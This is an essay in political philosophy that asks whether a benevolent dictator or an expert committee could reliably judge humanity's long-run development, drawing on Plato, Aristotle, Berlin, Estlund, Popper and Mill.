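# Could a Benign Dictator or an Expert Committee Reliably Identify the Wise Course for Human Development?

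## What the claim says and what it would need to be true

A benign dictator is a single ruler who sincerely seeks the good of the people ruled and whom nobody can overrule or remove. An expert committee is a small group chosen for its knowledge, whose judgement everyone else must follow or follows in practice. Most writing on the two is about whether they should govern a state. A larger question is whether either could reliably identify the wise course for human development, meaning the long-run direction of population size, human traits, institutions and values.

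The idea goes back at least to Plato, who called his ideal rulers Guardians. In *On Democracy*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) judged the case for such guardians to have always been the main rival to democratic ideas, and he presented a strong version of it. His imagined guardians accept that everyone's interests deserve equal weight, but ask for exclusive authority on the grounds that they know better than most people how to serve those interests. Their analogies are hard to dismiss. Patients trust surgeons, and passengers trust pilots. Children need guardians because they cannot yet judge their own interests, and adults are supposed to be able to judge theirs but regret many of their decisions.

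The case is somewhat stronger for the whole species than for a single state. The people who will live with the results in two hundred years have no vote today. The size of humanity results from millions of separate decisions by couples, none of whom is deciding how large it should be. Elected governments face the voters every few years, while a change in what people are like may take generations to show. In its strongest form, the claim is that humanity can develop in better and worse ways, that a few people of good will could see which is which, and that everyone else would do well to let them decide.

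"Benign" describes a ruler's motives, and a well-meaning ruler can still be wrong. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) defines an expert on a matter as someone who judges it more reliably than other people do, whether through training, better information or anything else. Expertise in this sense is limited to particular subjects. A demographer may be excellent at forecasting births but no better than most people at judging whether a larger human population would be good. The claim therefore also requires moral expertise, the ability to judge moral questions correctly more often than most people do. Whether anyone has that ability is partly a question for experiments.

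"Reliably" refers to how often a way of deciding would reach the right answer across the situations it may face, with good rulers and bad ones, in quiet decades and in famines, so a lucky success is not enough. Rachel Kleinfeld (2014), in *Benevolent Dictatorship Is Never the Answer*, observes that political philosophers came to favor democracy when they stopped asking who could rule best and began asking which system prevents the worst rule. A claim of reliability must therefore cover the worst rulers a system would produce as well as the best. "The wise course" assumes that there is a right answer, and probably only one.

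### The six conditions

To help distinguish these, suppose that a treatment would let most people live to 150, and that a committee must decide whether humanity should have it.

| Condition | What must hold | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Some courses are better than others, whoever does the judging. | A world of 150-year lives really is better or worse than the present one, and the committee could be mistaken about it. |
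| Knowledge | Some people can know which courses are better, including what would follow from them. | The committee can foresee what happens to births, careers and inheritance when the old stay on for another seventy years, and can weigh the result. |
| Identification | Other people can tell who the knowers are. | The public can pick out the candidates who understand all this from those who only sound as if they do. |
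| Fidelity | The knowers and their successors keep to what they know once they hold power. | Members in their seventies do not approve the treatment because they want it for themselves. |
| Correction | Someone notices errors and reverses them. | If the treated turn out at 120 to be wretched, word gets through and the programme stops. |
| Right | Knowing better entitles the knowers to decide. | If the committee is correct that the treatment would be good for everyone, being correct gives it the authority to impose it. |

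Philosophers usually work with a shorter list. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the argument in three premises: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, starts from much the same three and points out that putting them into practice requires a fourth, that enough ordinary people can recognise the knowers to put them in power and make their power legitimate. Dahl raises fidelity and correction when he asks what happens to the guardians after they take office.

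Dahl's argument about knowledge is that governing is not a science. Choosing an end is an ethical judgement. Good ends compete for the same resources, and evidence alone never settles how much of one to give up for another. Even people who agree on the end disagree about the means. All this is true, but it proves less than Dahl wants, because a guardian needs only better answers than other people have, not definite ones. Estlund, who opposes guardianship, finds it hard to deny that some people are politically wiser than others. Shaveko (2024) goes further in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejecting Dahl's arguments against guardianship and doubting the moral case for universal suffrage because some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills that governing takes.

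Foresight is the harder part of the knowledge condition. In an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that every solution to a social problem creates new needs and problems that nobody foresaw. Children get the freedom or comfort their grandparents longed for, then face the difficulties it brought. These difficulties are a nuisance over an electoral term, but over two centuries they may matter more than everything a ruler or committee could foresee.

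Estlund thinks the weakest part of the claim is that others could identify the people who know what should be done. Even if such people exist, others cannot tell that they know it unless they can find out the same thing independently, in which case they don't need the expert. As stated, this is too strong, since people do find good mechanics without being able to mend a car. Estlund replies that everyone agrees what a car is for, whereas political goals are in dispute, so there is no agreed result by which to judge the candidates. Credentials do not help much when equally educated and experienced people disagree. His argument requires only that reasonable people may fail to recognise a wise ruler, and he does not claim that nobody ever can. Judging is harder still for long-run development, because it would take about fifty years before anyone could assess the committee that approved the longevity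 treatment, and by then it would have made many other decisions.

Dahl puts more weight on fidelity. He quotes Lord Acton on the corrupting effect of power and expects guardians, within a few years or a few generations, to favour their relatives and their own group and to use their monopoly of force to silence critics. A ruler who silences critics also stops hearing about mistakes. If guardians choose their own successors, as the members of a club do, an aristocracy of talent may become an oligarchy of birth. If they do not, someone else must choose, and the identification problem returns with every vacancy. Estlund is less alarmed because he thinks good institutions and good character can often restrain temptation. That is a fair reply for a committee with auditors and fixed terms, but it does little for a dictator whom nobody can overrule and who can switch those institutions off. Some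 errors also lead to lock-in, in which particular rulers or values become so entrenched that later people cannot change them.

### What the odds look like when multiplied

The claim needs these conditions to hold together. Suppose that each of the first five has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that all five hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

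Each step looked likely on its own, but the chance that all of them hold is about one in three. Each step would need a probability of about 0.87 to raise that chance to one in two, and about 0.98 to raise it to nine in ten. The calculation excludes the sixth condition because it concerns the right to decide and does not affect the chance of deciding well.

The figures are invented, since nobody has measured these probabilities. The method is also open to abuse, because a critic can make any claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough conditions. The phrase "given that the ones before it hold" partly guards against this. A society open enough to find its wise people may also be open enough to catch their mistakes, in which case the later figures should be higher. The 0.33 is the chance that the arrangement works in the way its defenders say it does, not the chance of a good outcome, since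 a ruler who fails one of the conditions may still choose a good course by luck.

One chance in three might also be the best available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry describes arguments from outcomes as comparisons with other methods of political decision, so an elected government has to be tested the same way. Suppose, with equally invented figures, that it scores 0.8 for standard, 0.6 for knowledge, 0.7 for identification (voters have to pick able people too), 0.7 for fidelity and 0.95 for correction. The product is about 0.22, which is lower than the dictator's.

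A democrat would do better to challenge the multiplication than the figures being multiplied. Multiplying treats correction as one more condition to be met, but a system that drops its mistakes quickly can work with much less knowledge at the start. It does not have to identify the wise course in advance if it can abandon bad ones in time. This seems to me the best reply a democrat has, though it is weaker where a mistake is irreversible, as some decisions about population size and human traits might be.

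### What "wise" could mean

If there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, much as there are facts about the distance to the moon, then the standard condition holds and the committee can be right or wrong about 150-year lives. The difficulty moves to knowledge and identification, because everyone could be wrong about such facts and nobody has an instrument for measuring them. Berlin described an ideal, which he traced to Plato, with three parts: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Independent moral facts would give a defender of guardianship part of the first and neither of the others.

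Estlund advises against denying that there is any moral truth for guardians to know, as some democrats would prefer to do. The denial is a deep and permanently controversial philosophical claim, and it doesn't particularly help the case for democracy, because if no decision is better than any other, voters can't get things right either.

On a relativist view, moral truth depends on the outlook of a culture or a person. The standard condition then fails, at least in the form the claim requires, because a course may be wise by one people's standards and foolish by another's, and humanity has no single outlook by which to judge its own development. A committee might still know its own culture's values better than most people in that culture do, much as a jurist knows the law. But long-run development changes outlooks. If very long lives made people cautious, and glad to be cautious, the treatment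 could be wise by the standards of those who had received it and unwise by the standards of those who had to decide on it, and a relativist would have no way to choose between the two. Democrats cannot rely on relativism either, because a relativist has no ground for objecting to guardians in a culture whose outlook favours them.

Berlin held neither view. He did most to make known value pluralism, the view that there are several basic goods which conflict and have no single correct ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* entry separates this claim about morality from political pluralism, which concerns how far a government may restrict people's freedom to act on their values. As a student, Berlin had assumed, like most of the great philosophers, that true answers to moral questions must be compatible. Machiavelli made him doubt this, because the hardness and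 vigour that build a republic on the Roman model are real virtues, as are Christian humility and the acceptance of suffering, but a state cannot be based on both. He took from the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico the idea that the Homeric Greeks were cruel and oppressive and yet made the *Iliad*, which gentler ages cannot do. He was already arguing that not all good things are compatible in a 1958 lecture, excerpted as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*. By 1988 he called it a conceptual truth that some great goods cannot coexist, so that more skill or more money would not remove the conflict.

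Pluralism does not make values a matter of taste. Berlin calls that view relativism: one person prefers coffee, another prefers champagne, and there is no more to be said. A pluralist thinks that people can understand the ends of a distant society, see them as worth having, and still criticise them. Yumatle similarly writes in *Pluralism* that pluralists, unlike relativists, do not treat culture as the final authority on values.

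For the committee, pluralism threatens the strong form of the standard condition, which assumes a single best course, and part of the knowledge condition. Longer lives would give people more years with those they love and more time to get good at things, but might come at the expense of a world that the young keep renewing. Even a committee that foresaw every consequence might find no fact about which of these to prefer. Berlin thought belief in a single best course was dangerous as well as false, because a leader convinced that he knows the way to permanent human happiness will accept any sacrifice to reach it and see no reason to let the ignorant choose.

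Even if pluralism is true, some courses are plainly worse than others. Berlin insisted that human ends are finite in number and that societies share a minimum of values without which they could scarcely survive. He saw no room for compromise over slavery or torture for pleasure. If one course does worse than another on every good that matters, it is worse under any ranking of those goods, so nobody has to know the correct ranking to see that it is worse. A treatment that gave people 150 years of pain and servitude would be such a course.

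Comparison is often possible in less extreme cases too. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, objected to the philosopher John Gray's reading, on which incommensurable things cannot be compared at all. Two things may lack a common scale and still be roughly comparable in value, with neither better and the two not exactly equal. This might be true of two great poets, and a slight improvement in one would not make him better than the other. Both are still better than a bad poet. Kleinfeld therefore overstates when she writes that politics has no right answer. Her preferred question, how to prevent the worst rule, makes sense only if some rule is worst.

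Pluralism leaves room only for a weaker claim, that a committee might reliably reject plainly bad courses and would have a real advantage in recognizing bad courses that do not look bad yet. Its expertise would be less useful for choosing among the rest. That does not mean the decision should go to individuals. In *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, Richard Arneson rejects the argument that because goods are incommensurable, the state should leave people free to live as they choose. He has a point, since if neither of two courses is better than the other, a ruler who imposes one of them has not chosen wrongly. But the ruler can no longer justify making the choice by claiming to know better.

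### Judging well and being entitled to judge

A dictator or committee could reliably identify the wise course and still lack legitimacy, the moral right to make decisions that bind other people. Similarly, a stranger who breaks into a house and rewires it correctly has done good work but had no right to be there. Instrumental arguments judge a way of deciding by its results. Non-instrumental arguments judge it right or wrong regardless of results, so a critic who relies on them can grant the first five conditions and still reject the dictator.

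Philosophers dispute whether any such separate ground exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arneson argues that power over other people must be justified by their interests or rights, so only the quality of the decisions can justify one distribution of power over another. If he is right, the sixth condition adds little, because showing that guardians decide better than any rival would be enough to justify their rule. Others appeal to liberty and hold that a people, like a person, has a right, within limits, to make its own mistakes. Peter Singer appeals to fairness. He argues that people who each insist on their own plan for a shared life are in effect claiming to be dictator, and that an equal vote is a peaceful compromise among those claims. A familiar objection to the appeal to liberty is that an outvoted minority does not get its own way either. The argument from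 fairness withstands this objection better, because it requires only that each person have an equal say, whatever the outcome.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he used this reply against the idea that economists should have more votes because they know best. He argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that they do, and that this doubt need not be well founded to count against the proposal. Viehoff finds this appeal to what reasonable people could accept hard to defend. He argues instead that the best reason to obey an expert is that one will act better by obeying than by working things out alone. On his account, if finding the right expert is as hard as finding the right answer,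 obedience gains nothing, so there is no duty to obey and the expert has no right to rule.

Neither argument applies to experts who only advise. Dahl cites the adage that experts should be on tap, not on top. A physician may know far better than the patient what the illness is and how to treat it, but the patient still decides whether to have the treatment. Advisers also have to meet a much lower standard than rulers, because someone who can refuse their advice does not need a guarantee of their lasting virtue, has a remedy if the advice turns out badly, and has surrendered no right. Most of the six conditions are hard to meet only when people cannot refuse.

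A committee can easily move from advising to deciding without noticing. Even without legal powers, it is in effect deciding if ministers sign whatever it sends them or if nobody else can check its work. Some experts, though, properly have the power to decide. Viehoff separates the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that expertise is a good reason to appoint her to an office whose authority has some other source. A judge should know the law, but her rulings bind because she holds the office, and a less learned judge's rulings would bind just as much.

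## Plato's philosopher-rulers

Unlike Viehoff, Plato tied the right to rule to expertise. In *The Republic*, a dialogue he wrote around 375 BC, his teacher Socrates argues that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers rule them, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. These rulers also decide how many children the ruling class has and who the parents are.

### The argument

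Socrates argues that ruling is a skill, like steering a ship or treating the sick. It consists in knowing what is good for the city, which only a few people are capable of learning. A sick man, rich or poor, goes to the physician and does not wait for the physician to beg to treat him. In the same way, people who need governing should ask to be ruled by someone able to govern.

Socrates tells the story of the ship to answer his friend Adeimantus, who has objected that people who keep up philosophy as adults mostly turn out strange or wicked, and that even the best of them are useless. In the story, the captain is bigger and stronger than his crew but rather deaf, short-sighted and not much good at navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has learned navigation, but they insist that it can't be taught and are ready to kill anyone who says it can. They drug the captain,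 seize the ship, eat the stores and praise whoever helped them as a fine pilot. A real pilot has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, so this crew considers him a useless stargazer. Readers usually take the captain to be the people of a democracy and the sailors to be the politicians competing to manage them. Socrates agrees that philosophers are useless in such a city, but he blames the people who refuse to use them.

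The story is a good argument that some people steer better than others and that the rest may not notice. It is a much weaker argument that the pilot should choose where the ship goes. Passengers decide that they want to go to Egypt, and the pilot gets them there. Plato therefore also needs to claim that there is knowledge of destinations as well as routes. Socrates says that behind the many things people call good or beautiful there is a single unchanging goodness and a single unchanging beauty, which the mind can grasp but the eye cannot see. He compares rulers who have grasped them to painters working from a model, and other rulers to blind people. Knowledge of the good matters most, because someone who does not know why justice is good will guard it poorly. The standard and knowledge conditions both depend on this claim. If Berlin's pluralism is right, rulers have no single model to work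 from.

When his companions press him to say what the good is, Socrates declines, saying that we know very little about it and that explaining it would be too much for him. Instead he compares it to the sun. As the sun makes things visible and makes them grow, the good makes things knowable and gives them their being. The argument is therefore conditional. A city would do well to obey someone who knew the good, but nobody in the conversation claims to know it. In Book V of *The Republic*, before proposing the most drastic laws in the dialogue, Socrates calls himself a hesitating enquirer and says that killing a man by accident is a lesser crime than misleading people about just laws.

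### Finding the rulers and keeping them honest

Plato would select rulers through decades of training and testing. The qualities he wants rarely occur together, because quick minds tend to be restless and steady ones tend to be sluggish at study. The candidates, who include women, begin with poetry, music and physical training. At twenty, the ablest start ten years of connecting the mathematical subjects they learned as children. At thirty, the best of these spend five years on dialectic, a method of argument by question and answer that examines its own assumptions, and then fifteen years in military commands and junior offices. At fifty, those who have done best in both study and practice go on to see the good itself, and then take turns ruling as a duty. Plato requires them to match other people in experience and virtue as well as surpass them in knowledge, so it is unfair to describe them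 as merely scholars in power.

The examination works only if the examiners have already passed it, so each generation of rulers can choose the next, but nobody is qualified to choose the first. Socrates relies on luck to supply the first ruler. Some king's son may happen to have a philosopher's nature, and one such man is enough if his city obeys him. Socrates also expects ordinary people to accept philosophers as rulers if someone gently shows them what real philosophers are like. This is hard to reconcile with his analogy of the ship, whose crew could not tell a pilot from a stargazer.

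His measures for fidelity are more impressive. Plato lets the rest of the city own gold and silver but forbids the guardians to handle either, or even to be under the same roof with them. The guardians own no land or houses, and they eat together like soldiers in a camp, on a wage that covers the year's expenses. Partners and children are common to the whole class, and no parent knows which child is his or hers. This addresses Dahl's expectation that guardians would favour their relatives, because each guardian has to treat every colleague as a possible brother, daughter or father.

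Plato's ban on private property and families for rulers goes much further than any modern rule on conflicts of interest, but it does not remove motives such as love of honour, dislike of contradiction and the sincere belief that one is right. Plato answers that a philosopher's desires run towards learning, like a stream diverted into another channel, and leave little for anything else. His support for this psychological claim is the comparison with a stream. He also admits that the most gifted people become the worst if they are badly educated, and that people with such gifts do cities the greatest harm as well as the greatest good. He therefore draws his rulers from the same small group that produces the worst ones and relies on education alone to make the difference, which is a reason to doubt that his scheme is reliable.

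### Breeding the guardians

Abolishing families also lets the rulers directly control human development. Socrates' companion Glaucon says he breeds his hunting dogs and pedigree cocks from the best animals in their prime, since otherwise the stock would degenerate. Socrates thinks the same holds for human beings. The best men should have children with the best women as often as possible, and the worst with the worst as seldom as possible, and the city should rear only the offspring of the best. Women bear children for the city between the ages of twenty and forty, and men father them from the time they are past their fastest running until they are fifty-five. The rulers set the number of marriages to keep the population steady, allowing for war and disease. Officials take the children of good parents to a communal nursery and secretly dispose of the children of inferior parents and any born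 defective. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), notes that scholars disagree about whether Plato's wording here is a euphemism for leaving these children to die. He also remarks that eugenics had got no further by his own time.

The rulers hide how they match couples because the guardians would quarrel if they knew. They hold wedding festivals where couples appear to be chosen by lot, but they rig the lots so that an inferior man blames his luck. They reward young men who distinguish themselves in war with more opportunities to sleep with women, which also gives the rulers a pretext for having these men father more of the children. Plato has Socrates compare these lies to drugs that only a bold and skilled physician should prescribe.

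The comparison with dogs has the same gap as the story of the ship, because a breeder knows what he wants a hound for, while people disagree about what a human life is for. The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A guardian who thinks his partner was chosen by lot does not know there is a policy, so he cannot object to it, report that it is going badly, or tell the rulers that they have been selecting for the wrong trait.

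Plato predicts that the scheme will fail. In Book VIII, Socrates has the Muses explain how so good a city could decline. Marongiu (2022) separates two explanations in the passage: everything that comes into being must decay, and living things have fruitful and barren periods. A "geometric number" governs the right times for human births, but Plato describes it so obscurely that readers have calculated values as far apart as 8,000 and 12,960,000. The rulers, though wise, will miss these times when they arrange marriages. The children of these marriages turn out worse than their parents, but the best of them still take office. They neglect education and lose the ability to sort people by the metals that, in the city's founding myth, the god mixed into their souls: gold for rulers, silver for soldiers, and iron and bronze for farmers and craftsmen. The metals mix, factions form, and the guardians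 divide the land and houses among themselves.

The Muses are partly joking, so their arithmetic matters less than the order in which things go wrong. Honest rulers first make an error of knowledge, which produces successors who are less able to notice the error and less inclined to keep the rules. A bad breeding policy may therefore make the next generation worse at recognizing the mistake, whereas a bad tax leaves them about as able to recognize it as the last generation was.

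### The attempt at Syracuse

Events in Sicily provided a rough test of Socrates' remark that one ruler is enough. In 367 BC Dionysius I, the ruler of Syracuse, died and left the city to his son, Dionysius II, who was about thirty. Dion, a relative by marriage who had been a follower of Plato for about twenty years, thought the new ruler might take to philosophy and persuaded him to invite Plato to court. The main account is the *Seventh Letter*, which bears Plato's name and is addressed to Dion's friends. According to the letter, Plato had misgivings but went, partly because he would have been ashamed to seem a man of mere words. Within a few months Dionysius accused Dion of plotting against him and put him on a boat out of Sicily.

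Plato went home, and returned in 361 after Dionysius made his return a condition for settling Dion's affairs. This time he used a test that the letter recommends for tyrants: describe how long and laborious the study of philosophy is, and see whether the pupil is put off. Dionysius listened to him once, behaved as though he already knew the important parts, and reportedly wrote a book on the subject. Plato became almost a prisoner, until friends in Tarentum sent a ship for him. Dion took Syracuse by force in 357, and three years later a former associate had him murdered.

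Scholars have long argued about whether Plato wrote the letter. Myles Burnyeat and Michael Frede argue in *The Pseudo-Platonic Seventh Letter* (2015) that he did not. Others accept it as his, or think that someone close to him wrote it soon after the events, in which case the story could still be mostly accurate. If the letter is a later invention, we know much less about what Plato hoped to achieve there.

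Even if the account is entirely true, the episode is weak evidence. Dionysius had none of the thirty years of training, kept his property and his family, and never became a philosopher, so his reign is not evidence of how a philosopher would rule. At most it bears on whether a sitting ruler can become one. If one such attempt in ten succeeds, a single attempt will fail 90% of the time, and if one in two succeeds, it will fail 50% of the time. One failure is therefore only 1.8 times as likely under the first assumption as under the second. Plato had already described the difficulty in Book VI of *The Republic*, where a rich, well-born young man is surrounded by flatterers who want to use his future power. When someone gently tells him that he is a fool and must slave for understanding, he does not listen.

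### Law as second best

In two later dialogues Plato gives law a much larger place. The main speaker of the *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea, still holds that the best government is that of a person with true knowledge of ruling, who would be free to override the law. Laws are general and cases differ, so he compares law to a stubborn man who allows no exceptions, even for something better. He adds that a physician who leaves written instructions before going abroad would be foolish to stick to them on his return if the patient's condition had changed. But cities do not produce kings who are obviously superior in body and mind, as hives produce queens. Without such a king, the second-best course is to keep strictly to written laws. The visitor's concern is that a true ruler is hard to identify, since pretenders to the royal art are common and people rightly fear what an unchecked ruler will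 do.

In the *Laws*, probably his last work, Plato also doubts that rulers would act on what they know. The Athenian who leads the discussion says that no human being can hold absolute power over others without becoming arrogant and unjust. Even a man who understood what was good for the city would not keep to it if he answered to no one. Rulers should therefore be servants of the law, and auditors examine officials when their terms end. The rulers in the *Republic* deceive citizens with rigged lots, but in the *Laws* each major law has a preamble that tries to persuade them, as a good physician explains a treatment to a free patient before prescribing it.

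In the *Laws*, Plato is still not a democrat, and he still plans the size of the population. The city has exactly 5,040 households, a number he likes because it is divisible by every number from one to ten. A council of elders and selected younger men meets before dawn to study what virtue is and how the laws serve it. Scholars disagree about how much power Plato meant the council to have. The Athenian, the dialogue's main speaker, calls this city second best. Plato may have changed his mind about the ideal, or he may have kept it but come to think that people could live up to it less often. On either reading, the city gives nobody the unchecked power he had earlier wanted for wise rulers.

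### Aristotle's replies

Aristotle, who spent about twenty years at Plato's school, doubted that the wise few would judge better than everyone together. In the *Politics*, he compares a crowd's judgement to a feast to which many people contribute, which may be better than a dinner that one person pays for. He argues that each member of the crowd has some share of virtue and practical sense. When they judge music or poetry, different people notice different parts, and together they notice the whole.

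Aristotle says it is not clear that the principle that a crowd can judge better than the best individual applies to every body of people. He says it cannot apply to some, since the same argument would then work for herds of animals. (Researchers now use mathematics to study when pooled judgements beat the best single judge.) His crowd also excluded women and slaves, and he would have denied manual workers citizenship in the best state. He does not want the crowd to hold the highest offices, where its folly and dishonesty would do damage, but he warns that a state that shuts out many poor men fills itself with enemies. He favours the arrangement of the Athenian lawgiver Solon, under which ordinary citizens elect officials and call them to account but do not hold office individually.

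Aristotle argues that for some skills the maker is not the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. He is answering the objection that only physicians can judge a physician, so only people who know how to rule can choose rulers or hold them to account. His argument is also a strong reply to Plato's ship analogy, because it accepts that ruling takes skill but denies that skilled rulers should have the last word on how well they have ruled. It also eases Estlund's identification problem.

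The analogy of the cook and the guests works less well for long-run development, because the people affected may be born a century after the rulers have died, with preferences that those rulers altered. Citizens bred to be docile, for example, might report being very content with their rulers.

Aristotle's other main argument is about whether the best man or the law should rule. Supporters of kingship say that laws are only general rules, and that it is absurd to treat patients by the book. They add that even in Egypt, physicians who had to follow fixed rules could change the treatment after the fourth day. Aristotle counters with the argument that desire is "a wild beast" and passion distorts the judgement of even the best rulers, while law has no passions. Physicians do not break the rules of their art out of friendship, but officials often act out of spite or favouritism. A patient who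 suspected that his enemies had bribed the physician would prefer treatment by the book. Physicians who fall ill call in other physicians because they do not trust their judgement in their own case.

Aristotle turns Plato's favourite comparison, of rulers to physicians, against him, since people trust physicians partly because physicians have little to gain from harming them. He admits that laws can be biased too, because oligarchs and democrats each write laws that suit themselves. He also raises the problem of heirs. A king's children may be no better than anyone else, but expecting him not to hand power to them asks too much of human nature. Plato's answer was to abolish the royal family, which few other supporters of kingship have been willing to do.

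Aristotle nevertheless accepts that extreme superiority could give one person a right to rule. If someone so far surpassed everyone else in virtue and political ability that no comparison was possible, he argues, making him take his turn at obeying would be as absurd as claiming authority over Zeus, and everyone should gladly obey him for life. He disagrees with Plato mostly about how often anyone is that superior. Among people who are roughly equal, he thinks one-man rule is neither useful nor just.

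### Popper's replacement question

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the debate had started from the wrong question, "Who should rule?" He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while teaching in New Zealand during the Second World War, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* records that he called it part of his "war effort". As Conjectures and Refutations' *Who should be helped/hurt?* (2013) summarises his argument, this question assumes that somebody should have the final say, but any person or group can be mistaken, and often will be. Popper proposed asking instead how we can organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do not do too much damage. Decades later, in the Economist article *The open society and its enemies revisited*, he complained that Marx was still asking the old question when he asked whether workers or capitalists should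 rule. Kleinfeld's preference for preventing the worst rule belongs to the same tradition.

Popper also accused Plato of designing a totalitarian state. According to a UCL Press chapter on his work, *The Open Society*, he even suggested that Plato meant *The Republic* as a manifesto for his own appointment as philosopher-ruler. Popper's best evidence of totalitarianism is what the philosophers do when they take power. Socrates says that they will wipe the city and its people's habits clean, like a painter's board, before they draw up any laws, and later that they will send everyone over the age of ten out to the countryside and bring up the children themselves. Popper favoured small reforms because people can trace their effects and undo them. If rulers change everything at once, they cannot tell which change did the harm, and there may be no one left who remembers the earlier way of life.

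Specialists received the book badly. George Klosko's *Popper's Plato* quotes the political theorist John Plamenatz, who found much of it "careless, confused, badly argued or unjust". Klosko nevertheless judges that it has probably shaped modern views of Plato's politics more than any other work. One reply from Plato's defenders is that the city was never mainly a programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains that Socrates sketches the city because defining justice there should help to define justice in a person. This is true, but Socrates also insists that the city is possible, though difficult, and describes its marriage arrangements in more detail than the comparison requires. A second reply is that Plato's rulers do not exploit anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* describes an order in which each part of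 society flourishes, but not at the expense of the others. This answers the charge that the rulers have bad motives, but does not help much against the argument that they can make mistakes.

The best reply is that Plato did ask Popper's question of how to limit what bad rulers can do. The ban on property and the decades of testing in *The Republic* serve that purpose, as do the auditors in the *Laws*. But the safeguards in *The Republic* apply almost entirely to the time before a ruler takes power or to his private life. If a fully qualified ruler turns out badly at sixty, the citizens have no procedure for removing him.

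Popper's question still leaves open who decides that a ruler is bad and how much damage is too much. In a democracy the voters decide, and they can get it wrong. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* points out that Popper's account of democracy, as a way of removing rulers without bloodshed, does not help when voters replace people who believe in democracy with people who do not. A defender of guardianship could say that Popper has merely made the voters the guardians without asking whether they are qualified.

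That goes too far, because judging damage is easier than choosing a course. In *The Cost of Bad Rulers*, Kuypers (2026) cites the Athenian statesman Pericles's remark that not everyone makes policy but everyone can judge it, which is Aristotle's point about the guest and the cook. Voters can remove a government without agreeing on what a good one would do, or even on what the last one did wrong. They can also reverse their decision a few years later, which a city under Plato's guardians cannot do. Popper therefore still needs judges, but he asks less of them and does not need them to be right every time.

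His answer depends on the damage appearing while those responsible are still in office and on those harmed being able to speak. Bread prices and lost wars usually meet both conditions. A mistake in Plato's marriage festivals would not appear until the children had grown up, when the rulers responsible, who took office at fifty, would be old or dead. The infants whom officials had secretly disposed of could never judge the policy.

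## Mill's good despot

While Popper worried about bad rulers, John Stuart Mill asked what would be wrong with a good one. Chapter 3 of his *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) opens with an old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. Mill, an English philosopher who had spent most of his working life helping to govern India, thought this a "radical and most pernicious misconception". For the sake of argument, he grants the despot good laws, honest courts, light taxes and able people in every post, then asks what would still be missing.

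### What a good despot would have to see

Mill first points out that he has granted a lot, because a ruler would need more than good will to produce these results. He would have to be "all-seeing", with correct and detailed information about every branch of government in every district, and he would have to supervise it all in the same twenty-four hours a day that a labourer has. Otherwise he would have to pick out a large number of honest and able officials, and the few people who could be trusted to supervise them without being supervised themselves. Even a wise ruler would then still face the identification problem, because he would have to recognise thousands of competent servants. Mill doubts that anyone with such abilities would take the job, except to escape something intolerable and prepare the way for something better.

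Elected prime ministers also depend on subordinates and do not see everything, but opposition politicians and newspapers gain by exposing a minister's failures. A despot gets most of his news from people he appointed and can ruin.

Well-meaning rulers also overlook things. Mill's example is the British Parliament of his own day, in which the working classes had no direct part. He believed that its members sincerely wanted to help workers and were, if anything, too lavish in doing so. Yet he doubted that even one leading member of either House thought strikers had a case against their employers. He thought the workers' view was sometimes just as near the truth, though not generally nearer, and that Parliament ignored it. He concluded that people are the only safe guardians of their own interests. His account of Parliament is one observer's impression, but it is believable and does not assume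 bad motives. His conclusion also poses a problem for democrats when they plan long-run development, because no extension of the vote can include people who are not yet born.

### A passive people

Even if the despot overcame all these difficulties, Mill says, the result would be one superhumanly active man managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". Few people think hard about a subject unless their thinking might have some practical effect. Under an absolute ruler, thinking about public affairs has none, so nearly everyone stops. Scholars still pursue science, officials still learn the rules of administration, and families still run their own households. But the public knows about as much about larger questions as people know about a craft they have never practised. Their sympathies narrow too, because people come to care about what they act for, and they have nothing to do for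 their country.

Mill thinks a good despot may do more of this damage than a bad one. A bad despot who has satisfied his own appetites may leave people alone, but a good one insists on teaching them to run their own affairs better. Mill cites Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations restricted the main French manufactures to fixed processes. He also argues that the mild rule of the emperor Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his more odious successor, Tiberius. If he is right, a run of good rulers makes the correction condition harder to meet, because the longer people trust their rulers to think for them, the worse they will be at noticing and resisting the first bad one.

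Mill's remedy is for every citizen to take some actual part in government from time to time. Englishmen who sit on juries or serve in parish offices have to weigh interests that are not their own, and he says the courts and assembly of ancient Athens educated ordinary citizens in the same way on a much larger scale. This remedy partly answers the objection that one vote among millions has almost no effect, so by Mill's own reasoning voters have little cause to think hard either. His argument supports juries and local councils much better than a general election every few years.

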